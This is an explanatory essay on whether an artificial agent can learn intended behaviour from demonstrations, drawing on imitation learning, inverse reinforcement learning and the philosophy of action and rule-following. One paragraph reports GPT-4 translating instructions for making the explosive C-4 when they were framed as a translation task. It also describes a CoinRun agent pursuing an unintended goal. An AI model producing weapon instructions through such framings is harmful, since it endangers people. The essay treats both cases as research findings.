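# Can an artificial agent learn intended behaviour from observation alone?

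## What does it mean to learn intended behaviour by watching?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an artificial agent, such as a robot or a driving program, on examples of someone else doing the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a way of acting by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, whom they call the expert. Engineers use it largely because it avoids having to write the numerical score from which an agent learns by trial and error in ordinary reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for complex tasks it is hard to write a score that reliably produces the behaviour its designers want. People who know the task can often demonstrate it on camera instead.

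An old objection holds that watching is not enough, because the same behaviour fits many intentions and many kinds of act. A learner that doesn't understand the norms in force can't tell a correct performance from one that only looks correct. The closest statement of this objection in the AI literature comes from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. They were answering a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others that machines could learn human values by inferring preferences from behaviour. They replied that people judge actions by intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals (what someone would have done had things been otherwise), and that tracking preferences alone misses much of this. In one of their examples, one person calls a nurse for someone in pain, while another rushes over to hold the sufferer's hand. The two behaviours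 look contradictory, but both fulfil the same norm. One behaviour can also fit several norms.

### The nurse at the door

A robot on a hospital ward records a nurse at the door of a patient's room. Every time, she presses the lever of a gel dispenser and rubs her hands together before she goes in. At least four hypotheses about what she intends fit the recordings, and they predict different behaviour only in cases that the recordings may not contain.

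| What she is doing | The dispenser is empty | She is wearing gloves | A patient collapses inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever before entering | Presses it and goes in | Presses it, gloves on | Presses it first |
| Getting her hands clean | Finds another dispenser or a sink | Takes the gloves off and cleans her hands | Depends on what clean hands are for |
| Following a ward ritual | Makes the gesture anyway | Makes the gesture, gloves on | Skips it if custom allows |
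| Acting from personal habit | Presses it, perhaps without noticing | Presses it, gloves on | Presses it, unless alarm breaks the habit |

Ritual and habit look nearly the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the robot would have to watch other nurses, who share the ritual but not the habit.

Written hand hygiene guidance covers these cases. According to the World Health Organization's *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* (2009), staff clean their hands before touching a patient to avoid carrying germs to the patient from elsewhere in the hospital. They can use either gel or soap and water, so if the gel dispenser is empty, they still have to clean their hands, but with different movements. If they are wearing gloves when the need arises, they have to take them off. The WHO repeated this point in *Gloves do not replace hand hygiene* (2025). Fraser Health's *Hand Hygiene* (2013),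 the policy of a Canadian health authority, accepts that staff may have to forgo hand hygiene in an emergency, such as when a patient collapses. This exception separates two versions of the clean-hands hypothesis, because a nurse who valued clean hands for their own sake would still stop at the dispenser, while one who cleaned them for the patient's sake might not.

Even staff who agree on the purpose may follow different rules. *Electronic hand hygiene monitoring for the WHO 5-moments method* (Diller, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) contrasts the "In/Out" method, under which staff clean their hands on entering and leaving a room, with the WHO's five moments, which tie cleaning to particular contacts. The two can look identical at the door but differ inside the room. In one of the WHO manual's worked examples, a worker pushes a file trolley into a shared room, draws back a patient's curtain,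 and cleans her hands only then, before she touches the patient. Someone following the In/Out rule would have cleaned them at the door and could then carry germs from the curtain to the patient. A robot whose recordings stop at the door has no evidence of which rule the staff are following.

### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. In Skalse and Abate's version it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The reward function gives a number to each step, that is, to being in state $s$, doing $a$ and ending up in $s'$. It stands for what an agent is trying to achieve. The score for a whole run is the discounted sum

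$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest expected score from that state onward.

On the ward, a state might record where the nurse stands, whether the dispenser has gel and whether she wears gloves. The designers have to choose what it includes. If they leave out what she last touched, no policy defined over those states can follow the five-moments rule, because the rule depends on that fact. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that knowing in advance which parts of an agent's history will matter to a norm one has yet to learn is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm".

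A demonstration is a recording of someone's behaviour for a learner to learn from. The learner can use it in two main ways.

Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as labelled examples and trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally and that one can infer the correct action for a state directly from the data.

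Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a demonstrator's behaviour to infer the reward function they appear to pursue. A standard learning algorithm can then find a policy that scores well on that function. IRL needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their actions.

### Whose intention?

"Intended behaviour" can mean what the demonstrator was trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of intention in which an agent's intentions depend on its own beliefs. Suppose a nurse tries to disinfect her hands by pressing a dispenser that she believes is full, but it is empty. An observer who knows that it is empty, and assumes that she knows too, will infer that she had some other aim.

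"Intended behaviour" can also mean what the teacher wants the learner to do, and the teacher may not be the nurse. The managers who bought the robot may want it to disinfect its gripper, fetch refills, or count how often staff skip the gel. The nurse may not even know that the robot is watching. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier (2003) allow for "mentors" who are unwilling or unwitting, and do not assume that mentor and learner share goals.

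Intended behaviour can also mean behaviour that is correct by the standards of the practice. The WHO manual specifies that a gel rub should take 20 to 30 seconds and cover every surface of the hands. A nurse who dabs her palms for five seconds may be trying to disinfect her hands, and the managers may have picked her as the model for the robot, but she has not done it properly by that standard. The written standard doesn't always settle what is correct, either. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that norms have a spirit that rigid interpretation often fails to capture.

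When the aim is to find out what a person wants, the inferred reward has to match their true intentions. Skalse and Abate note that this match isn't necessary when engineers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) only as a tool for imitation, as long as the reward helps the robot perform.

### How much does the observer see?

In machine learning, "learning from observation" is a technical term. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses it for cases where the learner sees only a sequence of states, for example on video, and not the actions that produced them. When a person guides a robot's arm by hand, the robot gets both states and actions, because it can record its joint angles and the torques on its joints. The objection concerns how much of the scene is recorded, rather than whether the record includes actions. Torques would help the robot reproduce the nurse's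 movement, but they wouldn't show whether she was disinfecting her hands or performing a ritual.

The simplest record of behaviour contains only movements. *Workflows and locations matter*, a study of gel use across hospital wards, used records of this kind, from sensors that log each press of a dispenser and the volume of gel delivered. The sensors detect presses, and the monitoring system counts several in a row as one disinfection, which is a sensible interpretation that people built into the system.

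A richer record also includes the circumstances, such as the gloves, the empty dispenser and the collapsed patient. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) pairs each recorded trajectory with a "context", which may be an environmental configuration or a task description. A camera can capture an environmental configuration, such as the state of a dispenser, but a task label such as "disinfecting hands" supplies the answer the agent is supposed to infer. For the objection, then, "circumstances" means visible physical facts without labels.

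Human auditors of hand hygiene need more than such facts. The WHO manual requires them to know the five moments before they start, and it recommends broad experience of patient care. They record an action only if it was required. In one diagram in the manual, an observer finds six occasions that require hand-cleaning and sees staff clean their hands four times. Only three of those four count, because the other was not required, so compliance is three out of six.

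The broadest reading of "observation alone" covers everything the robot can see, including other people's reactions. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) gives the example of a mother who shakes her head just after her child yells in a shop. On the ward, a senior nurse might stop a colleague at the door and point to the dispenser. A reaction that marks behaviour as a violation is called a sanction. Even this reading excludes anything addressed to the robot: instructions, corrections of its own attempts, or demonstrations staged for it.

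### Three things called normative

To infer the nurse's aims from her actions, an observer has to assume that she acts more or less rationally, given her aims and beliefs. The behavioural models in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are mathematical versions of this assumption. In some, people always choose the best action, while in others they choose better actions more often than worse ones.

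A purpose is normative in another way, because it determines which act someone is performing and what counts as failing at it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *5 Moments for Hand Hygiene* gives the reason for cleaning hands before touching a patient as protecting the patient from microorganisms on the worker's hands. Without that purpose, the same rubbing could be a way of warming cold fingers. Philosophers of action say that one movement can be several actions under different descriptions. Rubbing hands without sanitiser fails as disinfection even if no rule requires sanitiser.

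Social rules are standards that a community upholds. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argue in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that robots entering human societies must conform to them too. The In/Out method is such a rule. A hospital could adopt or drop it by memo, and the same action by the same nurse would then be right one week and wrong the next, even though its effect on germs would be the same.

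These standards can conflict. A nurse who skips the gel to save time may act rationally, given what she wants, and still break the rule. A nurse who gestures at an empty dispenser may satisfy a ward custom without cleaning her hands.

### The objection in numbered form

Suppose that a learner has demonstrations and nothing else. It has no instructions and no prior grasp of what the ward's practices are for.

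1. *Mathematical.* Any finite set of demonstrations fits several incompatible hypotheses about what the demonstrator was doing and why.
2. *Empirical.* In situations that the learner will meet in use, some of those hypotheses call for different actions.
3. *Conceptual.* What makes one of those actions correct is the normative context: the purposes, rules and practices that settle what a piece of behaviour counts as and whether it meets the standard. Resemblance to past behaviour does not make an action correct.
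4. *Empirical.* Demonstrations do not supply the normative context to a learner that lacks it.
5. *Conclusion.* Such a learner therefore cannot tell a correct performance from one that merely resembles it, and observation alone is not enough for learning intended behaviour.

According to Premise 1, the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses, which is called underdetermination. More data can't always identify the right reward function, because two different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy. Whether Premise 2 holds depends on where the robot works. On a ward where dispensers never ran out, nobody wore gloves, and nobody collapsed, some of the rival hypotheses could fit the evidence equally well for years without consequence. Premise 3 is a claim about what "correct" means, so no experiment could refute it directly.

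How much premise 4 claims depends on what "observation alone" means. The premise is close to trivial if the learner sees only a log of dispenser presses, because the log doesn't record patients. If the record includes rebukes at the door, the premise is a substantial claim about what the evidence contains and what a learner can extract from it. Some philosophers would call the premise conceptual on any reading, because they think no record of past behaviour determines what would be correct next time.

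The conclusion is that observation is not sufficient, but a watching robot might still end up doing the right thing. Every learner has an inductive bias, which makes it prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well, and this bias may happen to favour the right one. Under the objection, that counts as help from outside the observations. The data may also happen to be good. Olson, writing on machine ethics, applies the term "epistemic luck" to a model that arrives at a true moral belief because its training data were morally correct. On a ward where every nurse skipped the gel, the same robot would have learned to skip it.

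## Why can one movement be several different actions?

When the nurse presses the lever, she also moves her arm, uses up some gel, makes the dispenser click and, if all goes well, disinfects her hands. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) argued that in a case like this a person performs one action with many true descriptions, rather than several actions, and that she acts intentionally under some of those descriptions and not under others.

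One of Anscombe's examples, reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, is a man sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Yet sawing the plank in front of him and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. So nobody can say whether he acted intentionally without first choosing a description of what he did.

### The man at the pump

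In Anscombe's best-known case, a man pumps water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house lead a murderous state, and the poisoner hopes better men will replace them. As the man pumps, his muscles contract, his arm goes up and down and throws a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm.

Anscombe sorts these descriptions by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. If someone asks the man why he is beating out that rhythm, he will say he didn't know he was. He thereby rejects the question, so he is not beating out the rhythm intentionally. If they ask why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is working the pump. He works the pump to fill the tank, and he fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives his intention in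 doing what the previous description covered. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) compares the descriptions to nesting dolls and concludes that, within an action, "the why is the what".

A nurse who wants to protect her patient has a similar chain of purposes. She moves her arm to press the lever, presses it to get gel, and rubs in the gel to disinfect her hands. A nurse performing a ward ritual also moves her arm to press the lever, but she presses it to do what people do at this door. The robot's recording covers the part the two chains share.

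A person can know about an effect of his action without intending it. Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If he is telling the truth, then by Anscombe's test he does not poison the household intentionally, though she denied that a man can choose his intention just by telling himself what it is. A film of his arm would look the same whether he meant to poison the household or was only doing his job.

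### Knowing without looking

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) explains this as knowledge that does not rest on any separate sensation. For example, people usually know that their knee is bent without relying on a tingle in it. The nurse can say that she is disinfecting her hands without watching them, while the robot has to infer her action from what it sees.

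This difference affects who can detect a mistake. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains, if the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper changes what is in the basket. Suppose the man picks up margarine when he meant to buy butter. The detective's list will accurately include "margarine", and only the shopper's list will show the mistake. A robot that records a nurse pumping hand lotion from the wrong bottle is in the detective's position.

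Asking the nurse would help, but people don't always know what they are doing. In Speaks's example, someone presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once and has to check the bottom sheet to find out whether it worked. If it did, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing it. People can also deceive themselves about their reasons. A nurse might sincerely say that she cleans her hands for the patient's sake when she really does it because the ward manager is watching. Speaks sees no way for Anscombe's definition to avoid this second problem. Self-deception also limits what an interview could add to the robot's recordings, though nurses presumably don't usually deceive themselves about why they clean their hands.

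### Winks and twitches

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described two boys who each rapidly contract their right eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, brought the example into anthropology and pointed out that a camera could not tell the boys apart. Ryle added a third boy, who parodies the wink to amuse his friends. If that boy practises in front of a mirror first, he is rehearsing. The original winker might also have been faking, to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy that did not exist.

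A wink differs from a twitch in that the winker closes one eye on purpose and a public code makes that movement a signal. Without the code, he could still close the eye on purpose, but it would not be a wink in Ryle's sense.

Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, stresses that Ryle's winker does only one thing, unlike someone who greets his aunt while patting her dog. Ryle also noticed that some verbs never name an action a person could perform by itself. An officer cannot order a soldier simply to obey. He has to order something specific, such as lowering his weapon, and the soldier obeys by lowering it. Complying with a hygiene rule works the same way. A person complies by pressing the lever, with no extra movement that a better camera could detect.

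Geertz adds a case from central Morocco in 1912. Robbers from a tribe in revolt against the French attacked a Jewish merchant named Cohen. Local custom entitled him to compensation worth several times his stolen goods. He went with a sheikh to claim it, and the robbers' tribe agreed to hand over 500 sheep. When he drove the sheep home, the French took him for a spy working with the rebels. They imprisoned him and kept the sheep, although he had told them what the animals were for. The French saw him with the sheep but did not recognise the practice that made this the collection of a debt.

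Descombes thinks Geertz goes too far when he compares the anthropologist's work to a literary critic's reading of a text. He argues that calling everything interpretation obscures the fact that a description can be false. This matters for the robot because the objection to learning from observation assumes that a robot can be wrong about what someone is doing. If "she is disinfecting her hands" were only one reading among many, a robot that chose another reading would not be mistaken.

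### Acts that need rules

Peter Winch took the argument further in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), using the example of voting. A person can vote only in a society with the right political institutions, and only with some grasp of how marking the paper affects who will govern. Someone in a society without elections might make the same mark on the same kind of paper, but would not be voting. Winch held that what people do in social life has meaning only because of rules, and that someone follows a rule only where it makes sense to say they could have made a mistake.

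The philosopher John Rawls gave a similar account of practices, by which he meant activities whose rules define their roles, moves and penalties. Chess is the clearest case. *From Observable Regularities to Rule-Governed Practices* (Just, 2024) points out that no excuse makes it correct to move a rook diagonally. Mistaking the rook for a bishop would explain the move, but the move would still be wrong.

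Just doubts that all social life works like chess. Leaving a shop without saying goodbye can be rude, but that depends on the circumstances, and no rule book settles it. Saying that a practice such as shopping has unwritten rules does not distinguish it from a mere regularity, because any regular pattern of behaviour fits some rule or other. This objection does not apply to voting or chess, because their rules are explicit, but it weakens the argument from those cases to every custom on a hospital ward.

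The nurse disinfects her hands and complies with the In/Out method in the same movement. Descombes recalls Aristotle's remark that fire burns the same way in Greece and in Persia, while rights differ from place to place. Disinfecting her hands works the same way everywhere, as fire does, but whether she is complying with the In/Out method depends on the rules where she works.

### Reasons as causes

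Donald Davidson was more optimistic about what an observer can find out. According to Linne's *Intention and Reasons for Action*, Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the primary reason for an action is its cause. A primary reason pairs a belief with a desire or some other favourable attitude. A nurse might want both to protect her patient and to impress the ward manager. Each desire would give her a reason to press the lever, but she may act on only one. For Davidson, the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to press it.

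Philosophers often present Davidson's view that reasons are causes as a refutation of Anscombe, but Speaks thinks the two disagree less than it seems. On his reading, she claims only that some reasons are not "mental causes", by which she means events in a person's stream of consciousness, such as a sudden image or hearing a knock at the door. A reason could still be a cause of some other kind. Even if Davidson is right, though, an observer has to find out which belief and desire caused the action, and many pairs fit the same behaviour. The nurse might press the lever because she wants her patient to stay healthy and believes that gel kills germs, or because she wants her patient to fall ill and believes that gel spreads germs.

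Davidson's answer is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that people are mostly right about the world and that their beliefs, desires and actions mostly fit together sensibly. This rules out the reading of the nurse as malicious, unless something else in her behaviour supports it, because her belief about gel would be wildly false for someone who works on a ward. Millgram summarises Davidson's conclusion as the claim that people can be wrong about particular things but not about most things, so Davidson meant charity as more than a kindly guess about human nature.

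Charity is itself a normative constraint, because calling someone rational means that they reason and choose roughly as they ought to, given what they believe and want. The interpreter can't first establish that the nurse is rational by listing her beliefs and counting how many are true, because the interpreter needs charity to work out what she believes. An engineer could build the principle into a robot, but the robot would not have learned it from the recordings.

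Still, Davidson's reply challenges the objection. The standard he needs is very general and includes nothing about wards or germs. If charity and ample context were enough, a learner would not need a prior grasp of each practice. But charity often leaves more than one sensible reading. A nurse who presses an empty dispenser because her colleagues expect the gesture is just as rational as one who goes to find a sink. Charity also works least well where people make systematic mistakes, since an observer could treat each mistake as evidence of an unusual goal.

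### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* formalises part of this debate mathematically. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance money were guaranteed anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

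The formal version uses a causal model, which specifies how an agent's decision affects other variables, including the agent's utility $U$ (a score for how well things go for the agent). Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat{\pi}$ instead. The agent intends a set of outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

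and no smaller set would do. The left side is the agent's expected utility under its actual policy. The right side is its expected utility under the alternative, with the outcomes in $Y$ held at the values that $\pi$ would have given them. $W$ picks out the circumstances in which the model holds them fixed.

Suppose clean hands are worth 10 points to the nurse and pressing the lever takes away 1. Pressing it scores 9 and walking past scores 0. If her hands were guaranteed to be clean either way, walking past would score 10 and she would no longer press the lever, so she intends to have clean hands. If only the click of the dispenser were guaranteed, walking past would still score 0 and she would still press, so the click is a side effect. For a nurse who gets her 10 points from performing the ward's gesture, clean hands would be a side effect too.

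This calculation uses the nurse's utilities and her beliefs about what causes what, which the robot can't see. The paper therefore adds a behavioural test, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The two definitions agree if the agent always chooses optimally, whatever the observer changes, and changes its behaviour only to gain utility.

The paper applies the test to CoinRun, a video game where an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent's successful runs fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the end". When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so "get the coin" was not enough to explain its policy. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

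The test needs three things that passive observation does not guarantee. The observer must be able to change the situation or wait for suitable changes to happen. The observer's causal model must match the agent's, and the agent must adapt reliably when its situation changes. A ward robot might happen to see a suitable change, such as a nurse washing at a sink and then walking past the dispenser, but it would still have to know that nothing else relevant had changed.

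An experiment with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 shows how changing the situation to test for an intention can mislead. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The added sentence may have alerted the model to the text's subject, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, so the test could be wrong to imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

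Habit raises a different problem. A nurse who presses the lever out of habit may press it even when she has just washed her hands, so by the behavioural test she does not intend to clean them. Yet if someone asked her why she was pressing it, she might truthfully answer, "To clean my hands", which would satisfy Anscombe. The paper distinguishes its notion from intentional action, so the two answers do not conflict, but anyone training a robot would have to decide which notion they cared about.

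### What would more context settle?

Much of the difficulty is practical. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, notes that a casual observer can often say at once that someone is crossing the road or buying a ticket. Identifying further intentions usually requires background knowledge or asking questions. A longer recording might include the conversation in which the man at the pump learned about the poison, or show what the nurse does when the gel runs out. Such evidence can make one reading much more likely than the others, even if it never proves that reading correct.

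The ticket example also shows the conceptual part of the problem. The observer sees the purchase at a glance because they already know what money and tickets are. Someone who knew about neither could watch the same exchange in perfect detail and would see only a person handing over some metal and receiving a piece of card. More footage might help that observer learn the practice, if watching can teach rules at all. Wittgenstein and Kripke gave reasons to doubt that it can. But no amount of detail about the metal and the card would make the exchange a purchase in a society without that practice.

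## Can a record of past behaviour settle what would be correct next time?

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil is learning to write number series. Told "+2", he writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and his teacher tests him on numbers up to 1000. When she asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, but he doesn't see what is wrong and says, "But I went on in the same way." Repeating the old examples would not help, because he has already continued them in the way that seemed natural to him. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from fingertip to wrist, instead of where the finger is pointing.

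The teacher can't settle the matter by saying that she meant him to write 1002. She may never have thought about that step, or about 1868 coming after 1866. She meant him always to write the next number but one, and they disagree about what that requires after 1000. Section 201 of the book states the resulting paradox that a rule can't determine what anyone should do, because any action accords with the rule on some interpretation. The same action conflicts with it on another, so it makes no sense to speak of accord or conflict at all. If this paradox had no answer, no recording of nurses at a door could make one way of continuing right and another wrong.

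### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke built an argument on these passages in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented it as the argument that struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and philosophers still disagree about whether Wittgenstein held it.

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that in the past she used "plus" for a different function, quus:

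$$x \ \text{quus}\ y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If she meant quus, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as before. Kripke agrees that the suggestion that she meant quus is wild, but he asks which fact about her makes it false. The number 57 is arbitrary, because everyone has added only finitely many numbers and there is always a number larger than any they have added.

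She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count", which she may have used for something that matches counting only when the heaps are small.

The same problem arises with the robot's recordings. Suppose the ward has rooms 1 to 56, and in every recording the nurse presses the lever before she goes in. The recordings fit the rule "clean your hands before entering any room", but they also fit "clean your hands before entering any room numbered below 57, and walk straight into the others". If the hospital opens room 57, the two rules require different behaviour, and the recordings don't settle which is correct.

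### Two kinds of underdetermination

This question may look like the problem of induction, which is that past observations don't guarantee future ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem by inventing the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", so it is hard to say why the evidence supports predicting that emeralds will still be green after it.

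If the robot faced only Goodman's problem, it could wait and see what the nurse does at room 57. But if she walks straight in, she may have forgotten the gel or correctly followed a rule with an odd exception, and the new recording fits both descriptions. Kripke's sceptic doesn't rely on missing evidence either. He allows the woman a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, and argues that even then she could find nothing that made her mean plus.

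Underdetermination is evidential when there is a fact of the matter but the available evidence leaves it open. It is constitutive when all the facts of some kind fail to make any one hypothesis true. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, separates Goodman's puzzle from Kripke's in this way. Goodman's is about how people can know something, and Kripke's is about what makes it the case that someone means one thing rather than another.

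The first premise of the objection to learning from observation, that finite demonstrations fit several hypotheses, is evidential. The third, that resemblance to past behaviour doesn't make an action correct, is constitutive. Better data could help with the first but not the third.

### What she would have done

One answer to Kripke is that the woman meant plus because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Her dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways, cover cases that her record doesn't. This answer would suit an engineer, since a long recording is a sample of what nurses tend to do. If their tendencies determined the rule, enough recordings would come close to revealing it.

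Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die, so nobody has a disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) traces the debate that followed. Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions are also unlimited in a sense. A glass is fragile even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of glass, whereas a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows she has the potential to be world champion.

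The second objection, which matters more for a ward robot, is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions fixed what he meant, he would mean some function other than addition, and 28 would be the right answer. By the same reasoning, a nurse who skips the gel whenever she is tired would be following a rule with an exception for tiredness, and she could never break it.

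One possible fix is to count only what people do in good conditions. Jared Warren (2020) proposed that someone means addition if she gives the sum nearly every time when clear-headed, and her share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as she does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a woman who meant a quus-like function and kept getting it wrong could have the same disposition. To exclude her, the definition of good conditions would have to require that the person means addition, but the theory was supposed to explain what meaning addition is.

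Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns what someone *will* do, while a meaning or an intention bears on what she *should* do. He applied similar reasoning to the idea that a machine might embody the rule. The *Philosophical Investigations* remarks that people who treat a machine's movements as already settled forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. Kripke argued that the movements alone don't show which of them are malfunctions, because that depends on what the designer intended. A robot that rolls into room 57 with a dirty gripper may be broken or working as designed, and we couldn't tell which from a complete log of its motors.

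### Too many regularities

Robert Brandom gave the general form of the problem in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns, and whatever the person does next will continue some of them and break others. A nurse who presses the lever on 200 mornings and walks past it on the next has broken the pattern "always presses" but kept to the pattern "presses on the first 200 mornings". If a mistake is simply a departure from the regular pattern in someone's behaviour, her record doesn't determine which pattern she was supposed to keep to, so it doesn't determine whether she made a mistake. Brandom called this gerrymandering, after the redrawing of electoral boundaries to get a desired result.

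Robert Brandom thought that a finite record of behaviour fits many patterns, and that adding sanctions to the record doesn't settle which one is correct. Rebukes are also finite behaviour and fit many patterns, and people can rebuke someone wrongly. In his own account, norms come from people treating one another as committed or entitled to do things, and he describes this treatment in normative terms from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that a pattern of commitments and entitlements also allows more than one interpretation.

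Simplicity might single out one of the many regularities that fit the record, since addition takes fewer words to define than quus. Kripke replied that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact, while the sceptic is asking what the fact is. Simplicity is also an odd account of how the woman knows what she means, because she doesn't survey her past sums and infer their simplest explanation when she answers 125. A robot watching her would have to do something like that, so simplicity may help an observer even if it doesn't explain what she means. That help is limited, especially when the observer must infer someone's goals and mistakes together.

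In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis based the preference for simplicity on facts about the world rather than on the observer's mind. He argued that some properties are more natural than others because the things that share them really are alike. He called quadding "worse by a disjunction" because it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Addition is therefore a better candidate for what someone means, whether or not anybody has thought about it.

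Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions. Lewis's approach also has difficulty with ward rules, because real norms are often disjunctive. A rule with an exception for emergencies counts as less natural than "always clean your hands before entering" because it adds a disjunction, yet the Canadian hand hygiene policy allows that exception. A learner that always preferred the more natural rule would correctly reject the odd exception for room 57, but it might also reject the exception for emergencies.

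### What the hoverfly is supposed to do

Millikan looks for the standard in biology. A male hoverfly that spots a passing female darts off on a course to intercept her. Biologists found that his turn depends on the angle $\theta$ of her image from the centre of his retina and on the speed $\omega$ at which the image moves across it, in degrees per second:

$$\text{turn} = \theta - \frac{\omega}{10} \pm 180^\circ$$

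If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the male fly turns through 130 degrees. He presumably doesn't calculate with this formula. But Millikan says that following it is one of his biological purposes, because his ancestors caught females and passed the mechanism on by following it.

Millikan then constructs a quus-like rival rule. Suppose no successful ancestor ever met a female whose image moved clockwise at 500 to 510 degrees per second. Under the "quoverfly" rule, the male does nothing at those speeds and otherwise turns as usual. This rule fits every successful chase in history, but the exception doesn't help explain why those chases succeeded, just as a fur-lined red coat's colour doesn't help explain why it keeps someone warm. Even if all hoverflies had a blind spot at those speeds, so that the quoverfly rule described their dispositions perfectly, a fly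 that did nothing would be failing by the standard of his kind. Millikan's account therefore provides a standard that actual behaviour can fail to meet, which the theory of dispositions lacked.

In her account, learned rules can inherit purposes. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding anything that tastes of soap, even if no rat has ever avoided soap before and even if the real cause of the illness was an infection.

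Her solution depends on the assumption, which she states openly, that the exception in the quoverfly rule is a real complication and not a simplification described in awkward words. She therefore needs Lewis's distinction between natural and artificial properties. Her account also has an uncomfortable implication if one extends it to machines. Training keeps some patterns of behaviour and discards others, a little as evolution does. If engineers train a robot to match a nurse's lever presses, its policy survives because it matched them. On this reading, the policy's purpose would be to match lever presses, and any clean hands that resulted would be a matter of luck.

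### Agreement with other people

Kripke's own answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that no fact about an individual makes it true that she means addition. Other people say she does when her answers agree with theirs often enough, particularly in easy cases, and when even her mistakes look like ordinary slips. They aren't reporting any further fact, but the practice is useful because it lets customers tell which grocers will count out five apples as they would.

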